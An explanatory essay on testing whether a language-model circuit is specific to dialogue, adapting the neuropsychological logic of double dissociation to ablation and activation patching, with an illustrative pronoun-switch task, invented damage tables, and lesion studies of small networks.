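# Testing whether a language model circuit is specific to dialogue: double dissociation by ablation and patching

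## Lesion logic and the parts of a language model

In a double dissociation, one brain injury impairs one ability but spares another, and a different injury does the reverse. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, infer from this pattern that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models have borrowed the vocabulary of lesions and some of this reasoning, because they too can disable part of a system and see what stops working.

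Suppose a researcher finds a small set of components in a chat model whose removal ruins its conversation. The set may serve dialogue in particular, or it may serve something that nearly all text requires, in which case removing it would harm the model's performance on screenplays about as much as on chat. A double dissociation would favour the first explanation: disabling the set would harm performance on chat but not on closely matched text that is not chat, and disabling a second set would do the reverse. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole test on dialogue. The reasons to trust or doubt the test come from studies of brain-damaged patients and from experiments on related questions about language models.

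### From one injury to two

The term "double dissociation" comes from the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Davies's *Double Dissociation* (2010) starts from Teuber's 1955 argument, which began with the finding that damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Davies separates two questions about such a finding. The localisation question is whether the temporal lobes are the only regions that contribute to visual discrimination, and the dedication question is whether visual discrimination is the only ability they contribute to.

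If patients with temporal lobe damage can no longer tell things apart by sight but can still do so by touch, that doesn't prove the temporal lobes are specifically visual. Teuber objected that both abilities could depend on the temporal lobes, and that moderate damage might take away visual discrimination first because it is more vulnerable.

He had in mind some work on rats by Karl Lashley. Lashley found that a lesion anywhere in the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, provided the lesion took more than 15 per cent of the tissue, whereas the habit of running a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50 per cent. A rat that had lost 30 per cent would therefore fail in the complex maze and manage the simple one, and nobody would conclude that it had lost a region for complex mazes. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice later made the same point with a patient who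 can read common words and not rare ones: the rare words are just more demanding. (Shallice's name for an apparent dissociation of this sort, where two tasks depend to different degrees on one shared resource, is a resource artefact.)

So a single dissociation, in which one lesion impairs performance on one task much more than on another, is weak evidence that the two tasks rely on different parts. Teuber asked for a second patient with the opposite pattern. For example, patient A performs normally on touch but poorly on sight, while patient B, whose lesion is elsewhere, performs normally on sight but poorly on touch. If sight were merely the harder task, the damage that impaired patient B's touch should have impaired his sight as well.

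Two patients from the early literature on memory show how much a second case can change the conclusion drawn from the first. In the 1960s the dominant model held that material reached long-term memory by way of short-term memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, although his short-term memory for digits was intact. The model could explain HM's case, because long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needed plus something more, which the surgery had destroyed. A second patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new material at a normal rate. When Shallice first heard about KF from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her that the case was "theoretically impossible". It was impossible only under the dominant model, and the two cases together moved opinion towards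 models in which some material reaches long-term memory by another route.

Teuber said that "conclusive proof" requires a double dissociation. Davies thinks this is too strong, and he seems right, because the inference is to the best available explanation, and damaged systems without separate parts can sometimes produce the same pattern. The second patient does rule out one rival explanation, that a single ranking of the tasks by difficulty accounts for all the results.

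### Two patients who read differently

The best-known pair for this purpose comes from reading, and Bullinaria (2005) gives the scores in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. The comparison is possible because English has regular words such as "steam", which follow the usual correspondence between letters and sounds, and irregular words such as "steak", which do not. Experimenters can add non-words such as "wint", which a reader has never seen and can pronounce only by applying the usual correspondences.

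Patient KT read 100 per cent of regular words and 100 per cent of non-words, but only 47 per cent of irregular words. Neuropsychologists call this condition surface dyslexia, and its errors often follow a pattern. In *Surface dyslexia*, Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues describe two patients whose errors on irregular words tended to follow regular pronunciation, such as "steek" for "steak" and "brode" for "broad". The patients also confused words that sound alike, for example taking "route" to mean part of a tree. They seem to have been sounding words out and then taking the meaning from the sound.

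Patient WB had the opposite trouble, phonological dyslexia. He read 90 per cent of real words and could not read even the simplest non-words.

KT's scores alone could be explained by irregular words being harder, as they plausibly are. WB's scores make that explanation difficult to defend, because non-words were easy for KT but impossible for WB, so no single ranking of the items by difficulty fits both people. The comparison is a little loose, since WB's 90 per cent covers real words in general and there is no separate score for irregular words. Many researchers concluded that reading aloud uses two modules, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules. Bullinaria points out that two modules working one after the other, instead of side by side, could fit the same scores. Even a clean double dissociation therefore supports some separation between the tasks but does not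 establish how the parts are arranged.

Later neuropsychologists dropped Teuber's requirement that the two lesions be in different places, because they wanted to make claims about components of the mind and cared less about tissue. Researchers studying a language model have reason to restore the requirement, since they choose both places and their claim is about what those places contain.

### What there is to damage in a transformer

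Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. A standard function converts the logits into probabilities, so that a token whose logit is d higher than another's is e^d times as probable. After the text "My name is Ana. Nice to meet you," a working model should give "Ana" a higher logit than "Tom". If the gap is 3, "Ana" is about 20 times as probable. Researchers often measure behaviour by the gap between two logits because it is more sensitive than checking whether the top answer is right.

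Between the input and the logits, the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for every token position. This is the residual stream. The model's layers do not overwrite the vector; each one computes something and adds it on. Leaving aside some rescaling, a typical layer does the following to the vector x at a given position:

x′ = x + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Each a is the output of one attention head, and m is the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which some papers call a "feed-forward network". After the last layer, another matrix turns the final vector into logits.

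An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its query and key matrices determine how much each earlier position counts, while its value and output matrices determine what information the head copies and how it adds that information to the residual stream. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Llama 3.2-1B, a small model by present standards, has 512, with 32 in each of its 16 layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so anything in a conversation that depends on what somebody said earlier must pass through attention heads at some point. This is why so much of the relevant research is about heads.

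A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. Researchers look for circuits mainly by ablation and patching.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average output, or its output on another input. The choice of replacement can change the result. Because layers add their outputs together, zeroing a head's output removes one term from the sum above. The researcher then measures how far performance falls.

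Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on a second, chosen input. To test whether a certain head carries the name in the example, a researcher would run the model on "My name is Tom. Nice to meet you," and store the head's output, then run the model on the sentence about Ana with the stored output in place of the head's own. If the logits shift towards "Tom", the head was carrying information about the name. Ablating the head might also lower the score for "Ana", but that drop could have many causes, including general disruption. Patching narrows the possible causes because the two inputs differ in one known respect.

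### What a stroke does not allow

Neuropsychologists study injuries they did not choose or control. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, list the resulting criticisms: the data are retrospective rather than experimental, a lesion rarely affects a single function, and patients partly recover. Researchers also cannot select a sample freely. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, started with a database of 410 people with lasting language impairment after a stroke, but could use only 214 for one test and 184 for the other because many records lacked transcribed errors or adequate lesion data. All of those people had damage to the left hemisphere only.

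In the other half of their study, Fridriksson and colleagues disrupted a model with 13 billion parameters, choosing the layer, the share of it to disturb and the amount of noise. Researchers can confine a lesion in a model to a single head or a single weight. They can reverse it by restoring a saved copy of the intact weights, and they can test the same lesion on the same prompts as often as they like.

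In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made 2,528 lesions in five models of about a billion parameters each. For each lesion, they chose one type of weight matrix, one layer and a severity s, then set each weight in the matrix to zero with probability s. They gave the damaged models prompts adapted from clinical tests of aphasia (language impairment after brain damage) and used another language model to check the answers for 21 symptoms.

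Attention lesions and MLP lesions were about equally harmful overall, with at least one symptom in 56.8 per cent of responses after attention lesions and 59.4 per cent after MLP lesions. The mix of symptoms differed. MLP lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions did disproportionate harm to fluency and to the sound structure of words. Neither kind of damage is therefore just a stronger form of the other, which a single dissociation could not establish. But the mix differed by only a few percentage points, which is far less than losing one ability while keeping another intact. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a newer set of ablations, finding discrete circuits for distinct language functions but also dense entanglement between the different patterns of impairment.

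The two approaches to aphasia disagree about how closely a damaged language model's symptoms resemble those of patients. Fridriksson and colleagues trained a statistical model on patients to predict the site of a brain lesion from a person's errors, then gave it the errors of their damaged language model. In 67 per cent of the picture-naming conditions, the predicted lesions matched those of patients with similar errors better than chance. Roll and colleagues found symptom patterns largely unlike those of patients, though their finer checklist may explain part of the difference. The disagreement matters less for claims about circuits, because a component could be specific to a task in a model whether or not any human brain has a counterpart.

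KT and WB were different people, so neuropsychologists who treat their scores as evidence about one reading system must assume that both had the same system before their injuries. A model avoids this assumption because both lesions can be made in the same network. Neuropsychologists also assume that damage only subtracts and that the undamaged parts work as before. This assumption can fail in a language model, where other components can partly make up for a missing one, even without retraining. Even an exact lesion puts the model in a state it may never have been in during training, so Roll and colleagues treat their results as a stress test rather than a measurement of what each part normally does.

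### The question about dialogue

If removing an attention head makes a chat model noticeably worse at conversation, the head might be doing one of several ordinary things. It might track names, so that the model does not confuse the user with the user's sister. It might copy earlier words, which helps in a chat because a good answer tends to repeat terms from the question. Or it might handle the word "you", which refers to the model when the user writes it and to the user when the model writes it.

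All of these jobs are also needed outside dialogue. A novel scene with two characters requires keeping track of their names. Contracts repeat their terms far more than conversations do, and a recipe or a letter can use "you" in every sentence. A head that did one of these jobs would still appear important in an experiment that used only chats, so the experimenter might well mislabel it a dialogue head.

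Teuber's question about whether the temporal lobes are dedicated to a particular function also applies to a circuit in a language model. If ablating the circuit impairs the model's performance on chat, the circuit contributes to that performance. If the same ablation doesn't impair performance on a screenplay with the same content, that is stronger evidence that the circuit is specific to chat, but the chat may simply have been harder for the model. To rule that out, the researcher also needs a second circuit whose ablation impairs performance on the screenplay but not on the chat.

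## The dialogue test step by step

If Ana says "I have lost my keys", Ben has to call them "your keys" when he replies to her. A model in a conversation has to make the same change. A researcher can use this pronoun switch as a simple task to test a candidate circuit, meaning the one they believe is specific to dialogue. The task and all its scores are invented for illustration.

The model reads Ana's sentence and the start of the reply, "I will help look for", and the researcher subtracts the next-token logit of "my" from that of "your". The start of the reply has to be chosen carefully, because the "you" in an opening like "Where did you last see" would favour "your" whatever Ana said.

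In half of the items, the right answer should be "my", as when Ana says "I have found your keys" and Ben begins "I was worried about". For these items the researcher reverses the subtraction so that the score is always the logit of the right word minus that of the wrong one. Without these items, a lesion that made "my" a little more likely everywhere would look like a lost ability to switch pronouns.

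The items are fairly easy to write in English. *Do LLMs Recognize me, When I is not me* (2024) deals with Turkish, where "I" in some reported clauses can refer to the person whose thought is being reported, even without quotation marks. A Turkish version of the task would also need items with such clauses.

### The same keys in five formats

| Format | The item, up to the missing word | Rival explanation it tests |
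|---|---|---|
| Chat | A special marker opens the user's turn, "I have lost my keys." Another opens the assistant's turn, "I will help look for" | None: this is the target |
| Plain transcript | The same sentences, with the ordinary words "User" and "Assistant" in place of the markers | The circuit only reacts to the chat template |
| Screenplay | The same sentences under the names ANA and BEN, after a line that sets the scene | The circuit follows labelled speakers in any text |
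| Quoted speech | Ana said, "I have lost my keys." Ben said, "I will help look for | The circuit swaps pronouns at any change of speaker |
| Second-person prose | You have lost your keys. A neighbour offers to help look for | The circuit only makes "your" more likely |

Ablating a true dialogue circuit should not hurt the model's performance on the control texts, which are the screenplay, the quoted speech and the second-person prose. It should hurt performance on both the chat and the transcript, because the transcript is still a conversation between a user and an assistant.

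Four of the formats contain the same two sentences and differ only in the material around them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) used this kind of control to study when models flag errors. It kept the content byte-identical and changed the role tag. It also reports that each model family marks a given role with different special tokens, so the chat items have to use the template that the model being tested was trained on.

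Second-person prose cannot match the others as closely because its speaker never changes. The right word also appears earlier in the text, so the model can find the answer by copying, whereas in a chat, copying Ana's pronoun gives the wrong answer. This difference can make a result very misleading, as the case of copying heads will show.

The screenplay is a control, even though it is dialogue in the ordinary sense, because the claim under test is narrow. It says that the model uses the circuit when it takes one side of a conversation, but not when it writes lines for other people. If the claim were only that the circuit handles talk between two parties, ablation should also hurt performance on the screenplay and the quoted speech, and only the second-person prose would be a control.

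### Scoring the damage

The intact model will not do equally well in every format, so raw drops are hard to compare. The damage score is the share of intact performance that a lesion removes:

damage = (intact − lesioned) / (intact − chance level)

Chance level is 0 here because a model that doesn't track who is speaking would, on average, show no preference for the right word over a balanced set of items. Suppose a lesion cuts the chat score from 4.0 to 0.4 and the screenplay score from 3.0 to 2.7. The damage is (4.0 − 0.4) / 4.0 = 0.90 on the chat and (3.0 − 2.7) / 3.0 = 0.10 on the screenplay.

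A damage score of 1 means that the model has fallen to chance, and a score above 1 means that it now prefers the wrong word. A negative score means that the lesion improved performance, which can happen because some heads work against the right answer. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) classes heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant for a given task, and *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) similarly separates heads that support an answer from heads that suppress it.

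The formula is unreliable when the intact model scores barely above chance. If the intact score is 0.4, a random drop of 0.2 counts as damage of 0.50. Researchers should therefore exclude any format that the intact model doesn't handle well.

### Four possible results

The other half of the test needs a control circuit that should matter for a control text but not for chat. Suppose the researcher has found attention heads that track open quotation marks. The table gives invented damage scores for four outcomes.

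| Outcome | Lesion | Chat | Transcript | Screenplay | Quoted speech | Second-person prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True double dissociation | Candidate | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | Control | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| General speaker tracking | Candidate | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| | Control | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Template detection | Candidate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
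| | Control | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| General damage | Candidate | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| | Control | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Even the true double dissociation covers only two of the formats, chat and quoted speech. Neither lesion reduces performance on the screenplay much, so the screenplay could still just be easier. To rule that out, the researcher would need another control circuit whose removal damages performance on the screenplay but not the chat, perhaps heads that attend to the characters' names above their lines.

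If the candidate circuit tracks speakers in general, ablating it harms performance on every format in which the speaker changes, but not on the format with a single speaker. That would be a real discovery about the model, but the circuit would not be specific to chat, because the model would also use it for novels.

Template detection is the easiest outcome to misread. Its scores for chat and quoted speech are the same as in the true double dissociation, so a researcher who tested only those two formats would mistakenly report a dialogue circuit. The transcript distinguishes the two outcomes, because under template detection the lesion has little effect once ordinary words replace the special markers. Similarly, in human memory research, Poirier, Yearsley and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, fitted a double dissociation between verbal and spatial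 tasks with a model that has no separate verbal and spatial parts. They had to assume only that the two kinds of task encode different features, and that a distracting task interferes to the extent that it shares those features. Template markers are such a feature, since they appear in every chat and in none of the control texts.

The table should make general damage obvious, but only because it includes the control texts. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises an earlier attempt to locate a "core linguistic region" for not checking whether other abilities survived. The earlier researchers had set parameters to zero and seen language abilities suffer across languages.

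### Why a large interaction is not enough

A common way to sum up such a table is to calculate an interaction, which is the difference between two differences:

interaction = (candidate's damage to chat − candidate's damage to quoted speech) − (control's damage to chat − control's damage to quoted speech)

For the true double dissociation this gives (0.90 − 0.05) − (0.05 − 0.85) = 1.65. Suppose instead that the candidate lesion scores 0.9 on chat and 0.3 on quoted speech, while the control lesion scores 0.3 on both. The interaction is (0.9 − 0.3) − (0.3 − 0.3) = 0.6, which is large and, with enough prompts, will be significant on any statistical test. But this is only a single dissociation, because the control lesion does no more harm to quoted speech than to chat. The result therefore does not weaken the objection that chat is the more fragile task.

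The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the score. Suppose a lesion cuts the chat score from a logit difference of 4 to 1, which is damage of 0.75. If the researcher instead measures the probability of "your" when "your" and "my" are the only options, the same lesion lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.73. Chance is 0.50, so the damage is only 0.52.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed one head or one layer's attention or MLP output at a time and tested whether each removal harmed comprehension and production differently. It withdrew its index for individual sites because the data did not determine the index's scale. Comparisons within one task are safer. For example, if chat scores 0.4 after the candidate lesion and 3.8 after the control lesion, converting both scores to probabilities cannot reverse their order.

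### One resource behind two curves

Comparisons within a task also guard against resource artefacts, which opposite dissociations do not always rule out. For example, chat and quoted speech might both depend on a single resource, such as the model's general capacity to attend to earlier text. As that resource shrinks, performance on chat could decline steadily, while performance on quoted speech stays high under mild damage and then collapses.

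| Lesion | Resource left | Damage to chat | Damage to quoted speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Severe | 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The severe lesion harms both chat and quoted speech more than the mild lesion does, as each column shows. The two lesions therefore differ only in dose, and the result is not a double dissociation. The rows can be mistaken for one because the mild lesion harms chat more than quoted speech, the severe lesion does the reverse, and the interaction is 0.40.

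Davies, following Shallice, presents this argument as a choice between two definitions of a double dissociation. Under the first, each patient does better on one task than on the other, and the two patients differ in which task that is. Under the second, patient A does better than patient B on one task, and B does better than A on the other. Only the second definition excludes the artefact, and Davies adds that meeting it matters more than whether each patient's better score is normal. For the pronoun switch, damage of 0.20 to a supposedly spared format therefore doesn't rule out a double dissociation, provided that the other lesion does clearly more harm to that format.

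A single shared resource cannot explain this result if more of it never makes either task worse. If chat is worse after the candidate lesion than after the control lesion, the candidate lesion must have left less of the resource. If quoted speech is worse after the control lesion, the control lesion must have left less. These two conclusions contradict each other. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a version of this proof.

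Partial damage can produce a double dissociation even when neither damaged part is specific to one task. Davies describes a system with two modules, each of which both tasks need. Partial damage to one module might produce a damage score of 0.70 on chat and 0.10 on quoted speech, because quoted speech needs less of that module. Partial damage to the other might do the reverse. A researcher can check for this by making the lesion larger. If performance on quoted speech collapses when the whole candidate circuit is removed, quoted speech also needs the circuit.

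### Reversed association

The proof assumes that more of a resource never hurts. The pronoun switch breaks this assumption because copying an earlier pronoun helps in second-person prose and hurts in chat. Removing the heads that copy might give damage of 0.70 to the prose and −0.10 to the chat, which improves because the model no longer tends to repeat Ana's "my". Removing the heads that hold copying back might give damage of 0.60 to the chat and −0.05 to the prose. These scores cross over even though the two removals change only how strongly the model copies, which isn't specific to dialogue.

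Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations, and they proposed a stricter criterion. They call it reversed association and define it as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks, which means that performance on one task neither always rises nor always falls as performance on the other rises. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, turn the definition into two requirements:

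- in one pair of conditions, both tasks change in the same direction
- in another pair of conditions, which may share a condition with the other pair, the tasks change in opposite directions.

A single process that helps both tasks cannot change their performance in opposite directions, and a process that helps one task but hurts the other cannot change their performance in the same direction. Meeting both requirements therefore rules out a single process, provided each task responds to the process in a consistent direction.

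The double dissociation already shows damage to chat and quoted speech changing in opposite directions. To test whether they can also change in the same direction, the researcher can remove the candidate and control circuits together and compare the result with the intact model. If the two circuits are what they seem, removing both might give damage of 0.92 to chat and 0.88 to quoted speech, compared with 0 for both in the intact model. In the copying example, the effects of removing both sets of heads would roughly cancel out, and none of the lesions would meet the criterion.

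Destroying half the model to get the same-direction pair would be unhelpful at best. Almost any huge lesion harms everything, so such a lesion would satisfy the definition even in the copying example. The result would only confirm that the two tasks depend on copying and on a working model.

Reversed association can occur without processes that vary independently of each other, contrary to what Dunn and Kirsner first claimed. In Kadlec and van Rooij's counterexample, performance is the sum of two processes, p₁ and p₂, where p₂ always equals −p₁². Although p₁ determines p₂, performance (p₁ − p₁²) rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. A state-trace plot shows performance on one task against performance on another. In simulations reported in *State-trace analysis* (2014), points on such a plot can fall on separate curves because a single parameter varies within what psychologists generally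 consider a single-system theory.

Even a result that passes the test may concern only a very small part of the model. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. Both foods pass through the same digestive system, apart from some chemistry that is probably quite late in the process. Chat and quoted speech presumably share most of their processing in a similar way. This would undermine the claim that the model has a separate dialogue system, but not a claim about a particular circuit.

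### Finding a circuit that chat does not need

The control circuit is probably the hardest choice in the test, because chat is ordinary text in most respects and requires nearly everything that a story does.

Heads that close quotation marks are a reasonable place to start. To predict a closing mark, a model has to represent that a quotation is open. Without that information, it might lose track of whether Ben or the narrator says "I will help look for", and then of whose keys these are. A chat template marks the turns by other means, so removing these heads should not harm chat performance, as long as the chat items contain no quotations. Heads that attribute speech, linking "Ben said" to the words that follow, are a riskier option because they may track speakers in every format, in which case removing them would harm chat performance as well.

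Ablating the control circuit must also lower the same score as ablating the candidate circuit does. Some heads could be essential for punctuation but have no effect on pronouns. If the candidate circuit is scored on pronouns, those heads can't serve as its control, and the researcher has to look for others. Scoring quoted speech by its closing quotation marks and chat by its pronouns would not solve the problem, because the two tasks would then differ in much more than format.

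General copying heads are unsuitable for the control lesion. The best known are induction heads, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes as attending to repeated pairs of tokens and copying information across positions. Good replies reuse words from the question, so removing these heads should damage chat badly. The pronoun score could fail to reflect this damage, because the mistake it penalises is copying "my". The researcher should therefore also measure how well the model predicts the rest of the reply, which a proper control lesion would leave intact.

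The candidate and control circuits may also overlap. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reports lesions meant to reproduce the symptoms of Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting, and of Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. Across 13 comparisons, the two kinds of lesion shared 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance. If the two circuits overlap like this, the researcher should repeat the test without the shared heads.

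Some pairs of circuits have contrasting effects when removed. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports how Google's Gemma-3-12B translates from English into French without 1 per cent of its heads. When the missing heads are "language heads", the model mixes French with English or other languages. When they are "translation heads", it stays in French but leaves out information or changes the meaning. Both failures occur in the same task, so this pair is easier to find than two circuits that separate chat from quoted speech.

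### Searching and testing on different data

Suppose a researcher ranks 512 heads by how much removing each one harms performance on 100 chat items, then keeps the top 20. Some of those 20 will rank highly only by chance. Testing the lesion on the same items would therefore overstate its effect, so the final test needs items that were not used in the search. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* used 192 prompts for discovery, 200 pairs of prompts for validation and 500 further prompts for evaluation. For the pronoun switch, the sets should also use different nouns and wordings, or the researcher may find a circuit that is specific to sentences about lost keys. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* found that lesions identified on two different tasks shared heads, but the impairment a lesion caused on one task rarely carried over to the other, which gives some reason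 for concern.

The test also needs more than one lesion size. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for removing one to five heads at a time, and the damage does not always grow with the number removed. On one task the intact model scored 100 per cent. It scored 18.2 per cent without one head, 4.7 per cent without four and 14.6 per cent without five, while its general performance never fell by more than 0.4 points. A researcher who tried only one size could have reported any of these figures as the effect. A crossover between chat and quoted speech is therefore suspect if it appears at only one size.

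The candidate and control lesions should also be about equally severe. *Reading Without a Reader* measured severity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the lesion. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For the dialogue test, the researcher could measure it on neutral text, such as encyclopaedia articles. If the control lesion changes the model's predictions on those articles ten times as much as the candidate lesion does, the lesions are too unequal for a fair comparison.

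Random lesions show how much of the result could be luck. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a small network that has only one mechanism, yet some lesions to it produce apparent double dissociations. With enough lesions, a few will fall in the tails of a bell curve and by chance hurt one task much more than the other. The researcher should draw many random pairs of lesions, with the same number of heads from the same layers as the real pair, and count how many show as strong a crossover.

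A handful of random draws is not enough. In *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of speaker tracking in audio models, the strongest case was an ordering that would occur by chance a quarter of the time with three random draws. With 999 random pairs, the real pair would come first by chance only once in a thousand tests. However, random pairs do not explain why a format survived. Backup heads may have compensated for the loss.

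### The nearest published work

There is no published test on dialogue, and the closest precedent concerns stories. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for components that become more active as a text becomes more like a narrative, as rated on a scale from 1 to 5. They studied three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for the components using about 13,500 short texts rated by a language model, and tested them on 394 others rated by people.

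Ablating the components made next-token prediction worse, and for neurons (single units inside MLP layers) the harm was greater the more narrative the text was. In Llama, the correlation between the increase in loss and the narrative rating was 0.65 for neurons, compared with 0.01 for random sets of the same size. For attention heads it was only 0.27. Liu and colleagues averaged the random baseline over 10 sets and used a science quiz as a control task. They did not look for a second set of components whose removal harms non-narrative text more, so their result is a single dissociation, and narrative texts may just be more vulnerable to ablation.

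Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran lesions in both directions. They identified the most important neurons for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, then tested every lesion on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 per cent when they did not. None of the four domains is dialogue. By adding chat and quoted-speech items to a set of tasks like this, a researcher could run lesions in both directions with fairly little extra work, but would still have to match the wording and include a transcript without the template.

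## Lesions in small neural networks and in a microprocessor

Neuropsychologists use double dissociations to infer the parts of a system they cannot take apart. Researchers can check whether this inference works by trying it on a system whose construction is known. Psychologists have lesioned small artificial neural networks since the 1970s, and two neuroscientists later lesioned a computer chip. Their results suggest several precautions for testing whether a circuit is specific to dialogue.

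### One network and two kinds of word

Patient PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Patient CAV had the opposite difficulty, reading 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones. Neither kind of word was harder for both patients, so an obvious explanation is that the brain has separate parts for the two kinds.

In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut produced a similar pattern by damaging a network that has no such parts. The network mapped a word's spelling to its meaning, and its meaning to its sound. According to Bullinaria, it had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. A layer of 10 hidden units connected the letters to the meanings, and another connected the meanings to the sounds. The meaning and sound layers also had 10 "clean-up" units each,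 which received a pattern from the layer and sent signals back to it. Over several rounds, this feedback moved a rough pattern towards the nearest one the network had learned. Plaut trained the network on 40 words.

He gave concrete words more features than abstract words. For example, "cat" would have many, such as being alive, having legs and running, while "hint" would have few. Words with many features depend more on the clean-up units, and words with few depend more on the direct route from the letters. Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units therefore mainly caused errors on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly caused errors on concrete words.

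*Commentary on Thomas* points out that standard neuropsychological reasoning would take this result as evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words. That conclusion would be partly mistaken, because both kinds of word use both sets of connections, although the two sets have different functions.

Plaut also found that damage to each location usually produced its typical deficit, but random damage to either location could produce either deficit. Two copies of the network with lesions in the same set of connections could therefore resemble PW and CAV, which is more awkward for the standard reasoning. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) tried to repeat this result in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*.

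Malharin and colleagues used a simpler network with no hidden layers, only 51 letter units connected to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained 10 versions of it on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made 10 copies of each version, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. They then measured how far each copy's pattern across the meaning units was from the correct one. Damage to the letter connections usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases.

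Malharin and colleagues count the mixed result as a double dissociation without modularity. Their standard is lenient, because any copy with a larger error for concrete words counts as one half of the double dissociation, however small the difference. When the results of 100 copies vary around an average, a few may well show a difference in the opposite direction, much as *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* would predict.

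Damage to the letter connections might also give more erratic results because the words are short. No word in the set has more than four letters, so each meaning unit receives spelling information through at most four active connections, and losing one can matter a great deal. A meaning unit usually receives signals from more than four other meaning units, at least for concrete words, so random losses among those connections should average out better. The copies did vary less after damage to the connections between meaning units.

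A researcher working on dialogue should therefore average over many lesions. If removing a random half of the candidate circuit severely impairs the model's performance on chat but not on quoted speech, removing a different random half might do the opposite.

### Regular and irregular items

Bullinaria and Chater reached a different conclusion in a 1995 paper. In their simulations, damaging a network produced only single dissociations if the network spread its processing over enough units, and the network lost irregular items first.

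This happens because training a network on one item slightly adjusts its connections, which also affects other items. In Bullinaria's partly trained reading network, further training on "dint" improved performance on "tint", because both words need the same adjustments for "-int". Training on "pint" made performance on "tint" worse, and training on "comb" hardly affected it. Adjustments for regular items therefore add up, while those for irregular items partly cancel out. Frequent items also have an advantage, because the network makes the adjustments they need more often.

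Bullinaria tested how damage affected a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. He trained it on 200 regular items, whose output was the input in a rearranged order, and 20 irregular items, whose output was random. Half of the items of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the other half. The network learned regular items before irregular ones of the same frequency, and when he removed connections, it lost the irregular ones first. Bullinaria and Chater had seen much the same order of loss whether they removed hidden units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added random noise to them.

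A little arithmetic explains why. Each output unit adds up the signals it receives to a total, S, and turns the total into a value between 0 and 1:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

If the right output is 1 and the researcher accepts anything above 0.9, S has to be above 2.2. In a large network, removing a random share of the connections has about the same effect as multiplying S by α, the share that remains, so the unit is right as long as αS stays above 2.2. Suppose S is 10 for a regular item and 4 for an irregular one. The network starts getting the irregular item wrong when 45 per cent of the connections have been removed, and the regular item when 78 per cent have been removed. This kind of damage therefore can't make the network get the regular item wrong while it still gets the irregular one right.

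In a small network, the sum S may depend on a few large contributions that nearly cancel out. If the contributions are 6, −5 and 2, S is 3. Removing the −5 raises S to 8, but removing the 6 lowers it to −3, which makes the output wrong. Small lesions can then harm almost any combination of items, and some pairs of lesions look like convincing double dissociations. Bullinaria cites Wood's 1978 model and Sartori's 1988 model as early examples. In his own simulations, many single contributions were larger than the total when the network had 30 hidden units, but very few were when it had 100. As he and Chater enlarged their networks, the double dissociations disappeared and only single ones remained. He advises using tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

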